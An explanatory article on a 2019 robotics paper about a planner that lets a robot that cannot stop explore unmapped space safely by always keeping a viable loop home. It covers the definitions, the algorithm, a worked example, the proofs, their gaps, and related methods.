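# Fridovich-Keil and Fisac on Safe Real-Time Exploration of Unknown Environments

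## Why exploring an unmapped place is hard for a robot that cannot stop

In robotics, motion planning means finding a path a robot can follow to a goal without hitting anything. Most planning algorithms start from a complete map, but a robot in an unmapped place has to build its map as it moves, using a sensor with limited range, and plan each move from what it has mapped so far. *Safely probabilistically complete real-time planning and exploration in unknown environments* (Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin, 2019) presents a planning method for this situation. The robot searches for a goal while always keeping a known safe route back to where it started.

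David Fridovich-Keil and Jaime Fernández Fisac contributed equally to the work. They and Claire Tomlin were at the University of California, Berkeley, at the time. The three posted the paper as a preprint in November 2018 and presented it in May 2019 at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). They make three promises about the robot. Safety means that it never hits anything. Liveness means that it never makes a move that removes its chance of reaching the goal by safe exploration. Safe probabilistic completeness means that if safe exploration can lead to the goal, the robot finds it with probability 1, given unlimited time.

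### The dead end

A fixed-wing aircraft needs airspeed to stay up, so it can neither stop nor reverse, and it has a minimum turning radius. Suppose it flies up a canyon with a sensor that reaches 200 metres, and everything within that range is clear. Further on, the canyon narrows and ends in a cliff. By the time the cliff comes into range, the walls are too close together for a U-turn. The aircraft has not hit anything yet, but no control input can prevent a crash. A car held at constant speed in a narrow alley has the same problem.

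Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that the robot must eventually hit something, whatever it does next. The robot made its mistake earlier, at the mouth of the canyon. Checking the path for obstacles would not have caught the mistake, because the map showed none ahead.

Exploring an unmapped place is much easier for a robot that can stop and back up. In his doctoral thesis, *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy*, Fridovich-Keil (2020) points out that a robot whose plans are purely geometric (lines through space, with no limits on how it turns) can always return to the start by following its plan in reverse. Other kinds of plan do not guarantee a way back.

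Two shortcuts are common in practice, and both fail for the aircraft. One is to treat unknown space as free until the sensor shows otherwise. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Janson, Hu and Pavone, 2018) gives an example where this fails even for a robot with brakes, because its stopping distance at top speed is longer than its sensing radius. If the world is empty, the best policy is to accelerate straight at the goal. But if there is an obstacle on that line, far enough away for the robot to have picked up speed, the robot hits it even if it reacts the moment the obstacle comes into range. Prior information that the way is probably clear doesn't help, because the robot can't verify it in time. A vehicle with no brakes has, in effect, an infinite stopping distance, so no sensor has enough range to make this shortcut safe.

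The other shortcut is more cautious. The robot plans only a short way ahead, entirely within space the sensor has confirmed to be free, and replans as the map grows. Often it picks a temporary goal on the boundary between observed and unobserved space. Each plan is free of collisions, but nothing ensures that a safe next plan will exist when the robot reaches the end of the current one. In the canyon, the aircraft could follow this rule exactly and still crash into the cliff. The rule even leads it to the edge of its map, where being unable to stop is most dangerous.

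The cautious approach normally works because the robot can stop at the end of each piece of its path. At every planning step, *FASTER* (2019), a planner for fast drones, computes one trajectory that may pass through unknown space, for speed, and another that stays in known free space and ends at rest. If the first turns out to be blocked, the drone takes the second. Drones using this planner reached 3.6 metres per second in cluttered places they had never seen. An aeroplane can't use this kind of backup because it can't stop in mid-air. Even for robots that can stop, dead ends remain a research problem. According to *DPNet* (2026), which covers predicting dead ends for drones with limited sensing range, backup and recovery manoeuvres can interrupt smooth flight and lengthen the trip in cluttered scenes.

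A robot that cannot stop needs another way to end its plans. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues end every plan either at the goal or in a loop through the starting point. Stating this precisely requires a map and a model of the vehicle.

### States, disturbances and the map

The state of a robot is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position, heading and velocity. Its dynamics are the equations that give the rate of change of the state:

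$$\dot{s} = f(s, u, d)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $u$ is the control input (such as thrust or steering), and $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind, that the controller cannot control. The model limits how large $d$ can be. Without that limit no guarantee would be possible, since a strong enough gust can push any aircraft into a wall.

The map labels every point of the environment OCCUPIED, FREE or UNKNOWN. At the start, most points are UNKNOWN. When an UNKNOWN point comes within the sensor's field of view, the sensor relabels it OCCUPIED or FREE. The set of points labelled FREE at time $t$ is the known free space, $\mathcal{X}_{\text{FREE}}(t)$. Fridovich-Keil and Fisac assume that nothing in the environment moves and that the sensor makes no errors, so known free space can only grow.

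### Two models and a game

Planning with the full equations of a vehicle is usually too slow to do in flight. Planners therefore use simpler equations, and the real vehicle doesn't follow the resulting plan exactly. Herbert, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2017), in the explanatory article *FaSTrack*, compare this to riding a bicycle along a path traced by a pedestrian. The path runs straight at a tree and turns ninety degrees at the last second. The pedestrian can make the turn, but the cyclist hits the tree. The traditional remedy is to treat obstacles as somewhat bigger than they are during planning. This helps, but if the margin is a guess, it doesn't guarantee safety.

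FaSTrack, short for "Fast and Safe Tracking", is a method for computing the margin. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in the original *FaSTrack* paper, introduced it, with Fisac and Tomlin among the authors, and the exploration method takes it over whole. It uses two models. The physical model is the detailed one above, $\dot{s} = f(s,u,d)$. The planning model is a simpler one,

$$\dot{p} = g(p, c)$$

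with its own state $p$, its own control $c$ and no disturbance. The planner computes paths for $p$, and a tracking controller steers the real vehicle after it.

Before the robot ever moves, an offline computation works out how far apart the two can get. It treats the chase as a game played on the relative state $r$, which describes the real vehicle as it would look from the planned one. One side controls the planning model and the wind, and tries to make the gap as large as possible. The other side is the tracking controller, which tries to keep the gap small. If $\ell(r)$ measures the gap, the outcome over a time $T$ is, in simplified notation,

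$$V(r, T) = \sup_{c,\,d}\ \inf_{u}\ \max_{t \in [0,T]} \ell\big(r(t)\big)$$

or in words, the largest gap that ever occurs when both sides play as well as they can from $r$. The planner and the wind may react to what the controller is doing now and has done before, though not to what it will do later.

The computation assumes the worst case, in which the planner chooses the paths that the vehicle has the most trouble following. No sensible planner does this, but the result then holds for every path the planner might produce, in any environment, so it only has to be computed once.

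For many pairs of models, $V$ converges to a fixed function $V_\infty$ as $T$ grows. Let $\underline{V}$ be the lowest value of $V_\infty$. If the relative state starts in the set where $V_\infty(r) \le \underline{V}$, the controller can keep it there forever, whatever the planner and the wind do. This set, expressed in the planner's variables, is the tracking error bound $\mathcal{E}$. The controller comes from the gradient of $V_\infty$, and the robot stores it as a look-up table. The robot has to use this controller only at the edge of the bound and can use any other inside it.

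Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of *FaSTrack*, work this through for a car. The physical model has five state variables, including speed and turn rate. The planning model has three (two for position, one for heading) and moves at a constant speed of 0.1, with a turn rate of at most 1.5. Solving the game took about 23 hours on a desktop computer and gave an error bound of 0.065 in the same length units. In their simulation the actual error stayed below 0.05, as one would expect when neither the planner nor the disturbance is adversarial. Looking up a control took about 2 milliseconds. For the quadrotor in the original paper, with ten state variables and wind of up to 0.1 metres per second, Herbert and colleagues found a bound of 0.81 metres in each direction, which is a large margin for a small drone.

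For some pairs of models, $V$ never converges. The vehicle then cannot keep up with its plan, and the bound grows with time. Fridovich-Keil acknowledges that there is no general theory of when a fixed bound exists. In practice, one runs the computation over a long horizon and stops when the answer has nearly stopped changing. The exploration method needs a fixed bound because its guarantees cover all future time.

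The planner uses the bound to check for collisions. The footprint $\phi(p)$ of a planned state $p$ is the set of points the robot would occupy there. The robust footprint $\phi_{\mathcal{E}}(p)$ enlarges this set by the bound to include every point the robot might actually occupy while tracking $p$. The robot therefore stays in free space as long as its robust footprint does.

This solves the problem of the cyclist's tree but not that of the canyon, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the planning model can stop instantly, their sensor only has to reach one error bound plus one planning step ahead. If it can't, something else has to keep the robot safe from one plan to the next, and they cite the 2019 exploration paper as one of two ways to do this. The planning model for their own car, as written, can't stop instantly because its speed is constant.

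The margin makes dead ends worse. At speed 0.1 and turn rate 1.5, the tightest circle the planned car can drive has a radius of $0.1/1.5 \approx 0.067$, so a U-turn is 0.133 wide. With a margin of 0.065 on each side, the car needs a corridor about 0.26 wide to turn round, but only 0.13 to drive straight. It can therefore enter a corridor between those widths but can't turn round in it. The simulated sensor reaches 0.5 ahead, so if the corridor is blocked, the car detects the wall about five seconds before reaching it, with no useful manoeuvre left.

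### Safe, reachable and viable

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues rule this out with three definitions. These use $\xi(t; t_0, p, c(\cdot))$ for the planned state at time $t$ if the planner starts from $p$ at time $t_0$ and applies the controls $c(\cdot)$.

Definition 1 concerns safety. A trajectory counts as safe at time $t_0$ if

$$\forall t \ge t_0:\quad \phi_{\mathcal{E}}\big(\xi(t; t_0, p, c(\cdot))\big) \subseteq \mathcal{X}_{\text{FREE}}(t_0)$$

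The definition requires the robust footprint to stay forever inside the space that the sensor had confirmed to be free when the robot made the plan. Both shortcuts fail, one because it counts unknown space as free and the other because its trajectory ends at the edge of the map. A vehicle with constant speed can satisfy the definition only by turning back on itself within known free space.

Definition 2 gives two sets of states. The safe forward reachable set of a set $L$ contains the states the robot can get to from $L$ without leaving known free space on the way. Write $p \to p'$ if some choice of controls takes the planned state from $p$ to $p'$ while its robust footprint stays inside $\mathcal{X}_{\text{FREE}}(t_0)$. Then

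$$\Omega_F(L; t_0) = \big\{p' \;\big|\; p \to p' \text{ for some } p \in L\big\}$$

The safe backward reachable set contains the states from which the robot can get to $L$ under the same condition. The formula is the same with the two ends exchanged:

$$\Omega_B(L; t_0) = \big\{p' \;\big|\; p' \to p \text{ for some } p \in L\big\}$$

The two sets are the same for a robot that can retrace its steps, but they can differ greatly for an aircraft. An aircraft's state includes its heading, so flying into a canyon and flying out of it involve different states.

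Definition 3 picks out the states the robot may use. Let $p_{\text{home}}$ be the state it starts from and $p_{\text{goal}}$ the one it is looking for. A state $p$ is viable at time $t_0$ if

$$p \in \Omega_B\big(\{p_{\text{goal}}, p_{\text{home}}\}; t_0\big)$$

that is, if the map at that moment already contains a safe route from $p$ to the goal or back home. A trajectory is viable if every state along it is.

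A trajectory can be safe without being viable. Suppose a narrow passage opens into a round chamber only slightly larger than the aircraft's turning circle, and joins it along the edge, like a slip road onto a roundabout. The aircraft can fly in and circle forever without hitting anything, so Definition 1 holds, and it is not in an inevitable collision state. But it cannot explore any further. To leave, it would have to enter the passage in the opposite direction, and the chamber is too small for it to switch between turning left and turning right. A planner that required only safety could accept this orbit, but one that required viability would reject the passage unless the map already showed another way out.

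Safety in this sense also differs from stability, although some work in control theory uses "safe" to mean stable. Roughly, a system is stable if it settles back towards some resting point or path after a disturbance. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding collisions. A vehicle that converges on its target may still hit a wall on the way, and an aircraft wandering in open sky can be safe without settling on any point or path.

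The method enforces viability, but to do so the planner needs the backward reachable set. Computing that set exactly is too slow for a robot in motion, so the method approximates it from the inside with a graph of sampled states that grows as the robot explores.

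## How the planner explores while keeping a way home

The method builds two graphs. Each vertex is a state of the planning model, and each edge is a trajectory between two vertices. Edges are directed because the robot may not be able to retrace a trajectory. The forward graph $\mathcal{G}_F$ holds states that the robot can reach safely from home. The viable graph $\mathcal{G}_B \subseteq \mathcal{G}_F$ holds those from which it can also safely return home or reach the goal.

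Three processes use these graphs. Two of them, outbound expansion and inbound consolidation, add states. The third picks the trajectory the robot follows. Known free space only grows, so a route that was safe when the planner found it stays safe, and no process ever has to delete a state.

### Adding states

In outbound expansion, the algorithm draws a state uniformly at random from those whose robust footprint lies in known free space. The robot may have no way of arriving there with that heading, so the algorithm calls an ordinary motion planner to look for a safe trajectory to the new state from a state already in the forward graph. If the planner finds a trajectory, the algorithm adds the new state to the graph.

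Inbound consolidation takes a state that is in the forward graph but not yet in the viable graph, and calls the same planner to look for a safe trajectory from it to any viable state. One such trajectory is enough, because every viable state already has a route home or to the goal. It also makes the state's ancestors viable. These are the states on the route from home to the new state, and each can go forward to that state and continue from there. The algorithm therefore moves the state and all its ancestors into the viable graph together.

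The viable graph is always smaller than the true set of viable states, because sampling is incomplete and the planner sometimes misses a route that exists. As a result, the robot may pass up a place it could safely have visited, but it won't go somewhere it can't leave.

### Choosing where to go

Any cycle in the viable graph is safe to repeat forever, but a robot that only repeated its first loop would discover nothing new. The planner therefore picks a viable state that the robot has not visited, and routes the robot through it and back home. The trajectory ends in a cycle between that state and home, which the robot can keep repeating if no new plan arrives.

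As Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note, Tom Schouwenaars, Jonathan How and Eric Feron had already ended every plan for groups of aircraft in a holding pattern in 2004. That kept the aircraft safe but didn't ensure that they could still reach their goal. Routing the cycle through home adds that assurance.

The robot can start a new loop before completing the current one. Each new plan starts from the robot's current point on the old one and passes through home only if the graph has no shorter connection. Once the goal joins the viable graph, the planner returns a trajectory to it. Such a trajectory always exists by then, because the robot can reach either the goal or home from its current state, and the forward graph already contains a route from home to the goal.

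In their examples, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues choose the next state with an $\epsilon$-greedy rule. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the rule picks the unvisited viable state closest to the goal, and with probability $\epsilon$ it picks an unvisited viable state uniformly at random. The random picks matter when an obstacle stands between the robot and the goal. The states closest to the goal are then right up against the obstacle, and outbound expansion keeps adding more of them, so a purely greedy rule could send the robot back there indefinitely. Neither part of the rule considers how much unmapped space the sensor would cover from the chosen state, so some loops will add nothing to the map. They say that more efficient strategies are possible, and they don't report the value of $\epsilon$ they used.

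Trying to connect a new state to every vertex would become slower as the graph grows, and Fridovich-Keil and Fisac find that trying the $k$ nearest vertices is enough in practice. They measure nearness by Euclidean distance between planning states, which is crude for a vehicle that can't turn sharply. If the turning radius is 2 metres, a state half a metre to the vehicle's left with the same heading counts as very near, but the shortest path to it is slightly more than a full circle, about 13 metres.

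Fridovich-Keil and Fisac recommend storing three costs, such as travel times, at each vertex: from home to the vertex, from the vertex back home, and from the vertex to the goal. The algorithm can then compare routes when selecting a plan without searching the whole graph again, but it has to update the stored costs of ancestors and descendants whenever it adds a connection.

Finally, the three processes can run in parallel without waiting for one another. This matters for a robot that can't stop, because it still has a viable trajectory to follow when a slow search delays the growth of the graph.

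### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A robot moves at a constant 1 m/s and turns at no more than 0.5 rad/s, so its tightest circle has a radius of $1/0.5 = 2$ m. Its tracking error bound is 0.5 m in every direction, its sensor reaches 6 m all round, and it is small enough to treat as a point. At home it faces a long flat wall 3 m away, with a gap directly ahead that opens into a corridor 3 m wide. The corridor is a dead end, but the end is out of sensor range. The goal is somewhere behind the wall, and the ground to the robot's left is open.

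The robot first needs a loop through home. The tightest circle to the left takes it 4 m from home at the far side, or 4.5 m with the margin. That is within the 6 m that the sensor covers, so the robot can confirm that the whole loop is free before it moves. One lap takes about 12.6 seconds. If the robot moved at 1.5 m/s with the same turn rate, the algorithm would have no first plan, because the turning radius would be 3 m and the smallest loop would reach 6.5 m out with its margin, past the edge of the map.

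Now suppose outbound expansion draws a state 4 m ahead of home, which is 1 m inside the corridor, facing inwards. Driving straight takes only 1 m of width (the margin on both sides), so the planner finds a path and the state joins the forward graph. Inbound consolidation then looks for a way back. A U-turn needs

$$2 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.5 = 5 \text{ m}$$

of width, and the corridor has 3. Since the robot can't reverse, no other manoeuvre turns it round in less. The state never joins the viable graph, so plan selection never sends the robot there.

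If the robot were at the same spot but facing outwards, it could easily get home. It can't reach that state, though, because it would first have to turn round inside the corridor, so the planner never adds the state to the forward graph.

The robot can become unable to return home even before it enters the corridor. It needs 2.5 m in front of it to turn away from the wall, which is one turning radius plus the margin. A state 2 m ahead of home, facing the gap, is only 1 m from the wall. The robot can only go on into the corridor from there, so this state isn't viable either. The algorithm detects this without a special rule about corridors, because its planner fails to find a way back.

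On the open ground to the left, both processes succeed. Suppose the planner reaches a state A there from home but runs out of time while looking for a return path. A stays in the forward graph for now. Outbound expansion then samples a state B further on and reaches it from A, and inbound consolidation finds a path from B back home. B joins the viable graph, and so does A because it is B's ancestor, even though the direct search from A had failed.

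Each loop also enlarges the map. From the far side of the first circle, 4 m from home, the sensor covers ground up to 10 m from home in that direction. Later loops can go as far as 9.5 m that way, which lets the sensor cover more ground. If a route around the wall leaves enough room to come back at every stage, the viable graph gradually spreads along it until it includes the goal.

If the corridor had instead led through to open ground, the rejected state inside it could have become viable, but only after the robot had gone around and mapped the far end from the other side.

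### The simulation

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues demonstrate the method in a simple simulated environment. They programmed it in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework that connects the separate programs running a robot. The physical model is a light quadrotor near hover, with six state variables for position and velocity:

$$\dot{x} = v_x,\quad \dot{v}_x = g\cos u_1,\quad \dot{y} = v_y,\quad \dot{v}_y = -g\sin u_2,\quad \dot{z} = v_z,\quad \dot{v}_z = u_3 - g$$

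Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and the controls are pitch $u_1$, roll $u_2$ and thrust acceleration $u_3$. The planning model is a Dubins car, a standard simple model of a vehicle that moves forward at constant speed $v$ and has a minimum turning radius. In this case it moves at a fixed height:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta,\quad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta,\quad \dot{\theta} = c$$

A real quadrotor can hover, but the planning model used for this one doesn't allow it to stop. The simulation therefore shows the method producing the kind of plans a fixed-wing aircraft would need, although a quadrotor could do without them.

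To compute the tracking error bound, they describe the quadrotor relative to the planned car by its distance $d$ and bearing $\psi$, and by its velocity along and across the car's direction of travel, $v_T$ and $v_N$:

$$\dot{d} = v_T\cos\psi + v_N\sin\psi,\qquad \dot{\psi} = -c - v_T\sin\psi + v_N\cos\psi$$

$$\dot{v}_T = u_1\cos\theta - u_2\sin\theta + c\,v_T,\qquad \dot{v}_N = -u_1\sin\theta - u_2\cos\theta - c\,v_T$$

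The bound comes from the FaSTrack game, here without wind. Seen from above, the larger level sets of the computed value function are close to circles, so Fridovich-Keil and Fisac use a disc as the horizontal bound, which makes collision checks fast. They get the vertical bound from a similar game for height and vertical speed.

Some of these equations can't be right as printed. When the quadrotor is level, $u_1 = 0$ and $g\cos u_1 = g$, so the model would accelerate sideways at 9.8 m/s². The roll term uses a sine, so it correctly vanishes. Fridovich-Keil reprints the cosine in his 2020 thesis, but elsewhere in it he models a similar quadrotor with $g\tan u$ for pitch and $-g\tan u$ for roll, which both vanish in level flight. The equation for $\dot{\psi}$ also adds speeds to a turn rate without first dividing them by $d$. These look like misprints. They don't affect the theorems, which take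 the error bound as given, but the bound in the simulation would be wrong if the program contained the same mistakes. Readers can check this in the public code repository named in the thesis, HJReachability/fastrack.

KPIECE1, a planner from the Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL), connects the states. It grows a tree of trajectories and uses a grid to track which regions it has covered. Şucan and Kavraki (2012), in *A Sampling-Based Tree Planner for Systems with Complex Dynamics*, designed the original KPIECE for systems whose equations can't be run backwards in time, and focused its search on the less covered parts of the explored region's boundary. The OMPL version is simplified and uses a single grid, according to ROS's documentation page *Class KPIECE1*. Although the exploration method depends on a backward reachable set, a planner that only works forwards is enough, because inbound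 consolidation starts at the candidate state and searches forwards for the viable graph.

The obstacles are spheres, and the simulated sensor detects every obstacle within a fixed range exactly, in all directions. The goal is straight ahead of home, with a narrow dead end in between. The dead end is just beyond sensor range, so the way looks clear at first. The robot starts with tight loops near home, then loops through more of the safely explorable space, and eventually reaches the goal by a roundabout route.

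Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence for anything more. They say their main contribution is theoretical. They don't report run times, the number of trials, or values for the speed, sensor range or disc size, so readers can't tell how long the robot circled before it found the goal or how much longer its route was than necessary. They argue that planners using either of the two common shortcuts would tend to enter the dead end and crash. This is plausible given the fixed speed, but they don't report running such a planner.

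They did not test the method on hardware either. Fridovich-Keil's thesis includes flights with a Crazyflie 2.0, a very small quadrotor, in a room with motion-capture cameras, but he used the flights to test other parts of his work. In one set he tested a way of switching between planners of different speeds, and in another he tested error bounds computed with neural networks. The quadrotor stayed within its tracking error bound in both sets, which gives some support to the tracking layer that the exploration method relies on.

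*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), from the same Berkeley department and also with Tomlin as an author, presents a related method with more experimental evidence. The method treats all unmapped space as an obstacle and computes the set of states from which the robot can avoid obstacles forever. Any planner may steer the robot inside this set, and a safety controller takes over at its edge. Updating the set only where the map had changed cut the average computation time from between 21 and 52 seconds to about one second. In a test with a planner based on a neural network, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot drove through a cluttered room. It hit a chair without the safety controller but reached its goal when the controller was on. The researchers had mapped the room beforehand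 and gave the robot each part of the map only once its camera's field of view covered that part.

Bajcsy and colleagues list the exploration method among approaches that typically restrict the sensor or the planner. They are right about the planner, since any planner can connect the states but the method itself decides where the robot goes. The point about the sensor is less convincing, because their method also assumes perfect sensing within range. Restricting the planner also has a benefit, which is that the robot keeps a way home. Bajcsy and colleagues' safe set doesn't require one, so it would allow the robot to orbit endlessly in the small round chamber described earlier.

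## What the theorems prove and what they assume

Whether a state is viable depends on the map at one moment, but the map keeps growing during a search. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore need more definitions that cover the whole search.

Definition 4 introduces the safely explorable set of a state $p$, written $\mathcal{P}_{\text{SE}}(p)$. It contains all states the robot can eventually visit from $p$ if every state on the way is viable on the map it has at the time. In the notation used so far, $p'$ belongs to the set if there are controls $c(\cdot)$ and a time $t \ge t_0$ such that

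$$p' = \xi(t; t_0, p, c(\cdot)) \quad\text{and}\quad \forall \tau \in [t_0, t]:\ \xi(\tau; t_0, p, c(\cdot)) \in \Omega_B\big(\{p_{\text{goal}}, p_{\text{home}}\}; \tau\big)$$

This condition uses the map the robot will have at $\tau$, when it arrives, whereas the condition for a viable trajectory uses the map it has at $t_0$, when it makes the plan. A state that isn't viable now can therefore still belong to the set, as long as the robot can first safely discover a way back from it. The set depends on the sensor as well as the obstacles, so a robot with a longer-range sensor can often safely explore more of the same building.

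A state $p$ is live if $p_{\text{goal}} \in \mathcal{P}_{\text{SE}}(p)$. Theorem 1 proves recursive feasibility, which means that a robot starting from a live state stays in live and viable states. Theorem 2 uses this result to prove safe probabilistic completeness, which means that the robot finds any goal in the safely explorable set with probability 1 as running time grows without limit.

### Theorem 1: there is always another safe plan

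The theorem assumes that a first viable trajectory exists, such as a loop through home. There may not be one. The robot in the worked example had no such loop at 1.5 m/s. Someone launching an aircraft has to choose a place with enough visible open air for one full turn.

From there the proof is an induction over planning times $t_0, t_1, t_2, \ldots$ Suppose the plan made at $t_i$ is viable. Every state on it then has a safe route to home or to the goal through the space known to be free at $t_i$. By the next planning time the sensor may have added free space, but it has not removed any:

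$$\mathcal{X}_{\text{FREE}}(t_i) \subseteq \mathcal{X}_{\text{FREE}}(t_{i+1}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Omega_B\big(\{p_{\text{goal}}, p_{\text{home}}\}; t_i\big) \subseteq \Omega_B\big(\{p_{\text{goal}}, p_{\text{home}}\}; t_{i+1}\big)$$

All those routes still work, so the rest of the old plan is still viable and gives the robot at least one acceptable option. If the planner has found a new plan, that plan is also viable because it consists of safe trajectories between states in the viable graph. The plan in force at $t_{i+1}$ is therefore viable in either case, and the same reasoning applies at $t_{i+2}$.

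This argument holds even if every search after the first fails or runs out of time, because the robot then keeps flying its last loop.

Proving liveness takes one more step. A state with a safe route to the goal is already live. A state with a safe route home is live if home is, because the robot can go back and then do anything it could have done at the start, with a map that is at least as good. If the goal was safely explorable at the beginning, it stays so whatever sequence of plans the robot follows, and an unlucky choice of where to explore only delays the robot.

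The argument so far covers only the planned state. A corollary extends it to the real vehicle, because every collision check allows for the tracking error bound. The corollary fails if the wind exceeds the model's limit or the physical model is wrong.

### Theorem 2: the robot eventually finds the goal

Theorem 1 gives the robot unlimited time to search. Theorem 2 combines this with two facts about the algorithm.

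Fridovich-Keil and Fisac conclude from two properties of the algorithm that the viable graph must eventually include the goal, assuming that all the sets involved are bounded. First, the graphs become dense. Outbound expansion draws states uniformly from known free space, so every region with some volume eventually receives samples, and the viable graph gradually fills the set it approximates. Second, the robot keeps going to new places, since each plan has some chance of passing through any given viable state it has not yet visited. If part of the safely explorable set is still unmapped, the robot will eventually visit a state from which its sensor reaches that part. The map then grows, the algorithm samples the new space, and more states join the viable graph.

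The probability of 1 comes from repetition. If each round of exploration has a chance of at least $q$ of making the next necessary discovery, whatever happened before, then the chance of $n$ failures in a row is at most

$$(1-q)^n$$

which shrinks to zero. With $q = 0.01$ it is 37% after 100 rounds and about 0.004% after 1,000.

The proof shows only that the chance is nonzero in each round, which is slightly too weak to guarantee eventual success. If the chance in round $n$ were $1/(n+1)^2$, it would always be above zero, but the robot would still have a 50% chance of never succeeding. Uniform sampling should fix this. A region that makes up 1% of the viable space will contain roughly 1% of the states in the graph, so the random part of the $\epsilon$-greedy rule will select states there at a roughly steady rate.

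Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin (2018) called the method complete without qualification in the title of the first preprint, *Safe and Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments*. In motion planning, a complete algorithm finds a path in finite time whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The method does neither, so the published title, which uses "safely probabilistically complete", is more accurate.

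### Gaps and limits in the second theorem

The points below come from reading the proof, not from published criticism.

The density argument assumes that the low-level planner finds a path whenever one exists, or at least finds one eventually if the algorithm keeps calling it. A planner that systematically misses some kind of manoeuvre could leave part of the safely explorable set out of the graph forever. Trying only the $k$ nearest states as a shortcut adds to this risk, but neither problem affects safety.

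Paths also have to join exactly at the states in the graph, and safety does depend on this assumption. Planners that try out controls and simulate them forwards normally stop once they are within some tolerance of their target. If one path ends 10 cm from where the next begins, the planned state jumps by 10 cm, which the planning model doesn't allow. A vehicle at the edge of a 0.5 m tracking error bound could then be 0.6 m from its plan, where the safety guarantee no longer applies. This is easy to fix for a Dubins car, because formulas give the shortest path between any two states. For other planning models, the designer would have to enlarge the bound or use a planner that connects states exactly.

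There are two smaller gaps. A random draw hits any single state with probability zero, so the algorithm has to try the goal itself as a target rather than wait to sample it. A bounded environment also doesn't guarantee a finite search, because the map could grow by ever smaller amounts, like the sum $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \ldots$, without reaching the goal. A map made of finitely many cells fixes this, because every enlargement then adds at least one cell.

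The theorem also gives no time bound, so the search could outlast a small drone's battery, which lasts for minutes. If the goal lies outside the safely explorable set, the robot keeps circling and has no way to detect that the search is impossible rather than slow.

The most important limit is the restriction to goals in the safely explorable set. Suppose the corridor from the worked example, which is too narrow to turn round in, is open at the far end but longer than the sensor's range, and is the only way to the goal. The robot could reach the goal by driving straight through, but it never enters because it can't see the far end from outside. The goal is reachable but not safely explorable, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it. Any planner that requires a known way home would have the same limit, because from the entrance the robot can't tell an open corridor from a blocked one.

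### Other guarantees for safe exploration

Researchers have relaxed most of the method's assumptions one or two at a time, usually by giving up something else.

Fridovich-Keil and Fisac don't assume that the robot can stop. Janson and colleagues do in practice, because their planner checks before each move whether the robot could still brake in time while going straight, turning left or turning right. Janson and colleagues define a benchmark, the lowest cost that any policy can achieve without risking a collision with something unseen, and show that an idealised version of their policy attains it if the policy's guess about the unmapped space is correct. They don't prove that the robot reaches its goal.

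Perfect sensing is a stronger assumption, since real sensors make errors. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) and *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) both allow noisy measurements. They describe safety by an unknown function of the state and estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of its estimates. The robot enters a state only if the lower end of the estimated range is above the safety threshold. The guarantee holds with a chosen high probability instead of with certainty, and it requires the function to be smooth enough that a measurement in one state gives information about nearby states.

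Prajapat and colleagues also replace unlimited time with a bound. If the robot has to learn the safety function to within an accuracy $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the $\epsilon$ of the greedy rule), the number of measurements it needs is at most the largest integer $n^*$ with

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\gamma_{n^*}} \le \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\beta_n$ sets the width of the confidence intervals, $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements can provide, and $C$ depends on the noise. Halving $\epsilon$ raises the bound at least about fourfold. Each trip to take a measurement and return lasts at most $T + T_c$, where $T$ is the planning horizon and $T_c$ is the longest time the robot needs to move between two points of its safe set, so the whole exploration takes at most $n^*(T + T_c)$.

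However, their proof of full exploration excludes systems that can't approach the edge of the known safe region and turn back. Their example is a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction, so that once it is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid hitting it. A vehicle with constant speed appears to be excluded for the same reason, since the robot in the worked example can't come within 2.5 m of a wall head-on and still turn away. The safety guarantee and the time limit don't depend on this exclusion, so their method would still keep such a vehicle safe and finish in time, but it might stop before exploring everything it could. Fridovich-Keil and Fisac avoid this difficulty by guaranteeing exploration only of the safely explorable set, which already leaves out whatever the vehicle can't approach and return from.

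The assumption of a static world is the hardest to drop, because Theorem 1 depends on free space never shrinking. A moving obstacle may block a route home that was clear earlier. Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026), in *SANDO*, a planner for drones among moving obstacles, acknowledge that their setting doesn't meet the conditions for recursive feasibility. The planner enlarges each obstacle by the furthest it could travel in the time available, which keeps the drone safe until its current plan ends. If the drone hasn't found a new plan by then, it hovers, and an obstacle may hit it. They report twelve safe flights among moving obstacles. In one, the drone first tracked an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the two were closest, and 78% of replanning attempts failed over the next 2.5 seconds.

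Bajcsy and colleagues also assume a static world and a perfect sensor, and they guarantee only that the robot avoids collisions. Like Theorem 1, their guarantee relies on free space only growing. The last safe set they computed therefore remains valid while the computer works on the next one, so a late update makes the robot more cautious but not less safe. They also start each new computation from the old set, and prove that this never labels an unsafe state as safe. With local updates, it wrongly excluded at most about 0.5% of states from the safe set.

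The closest recent counterpart to Theorem 2 is in *SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, August 2026). Their drone has a forward-facing camera with a limited field of view, and it may enter a space only after observing the whole volume its body will sweep through. They prove that the drone reaches the goal after finitely many rounds of sensing and replanning if some finite sequence of safe observations would open a path there. This condition corresponds to the requirement that the goal be safely explorable. They too assume error-free sensing and a static world, and they allow the planner unlimited computation time.

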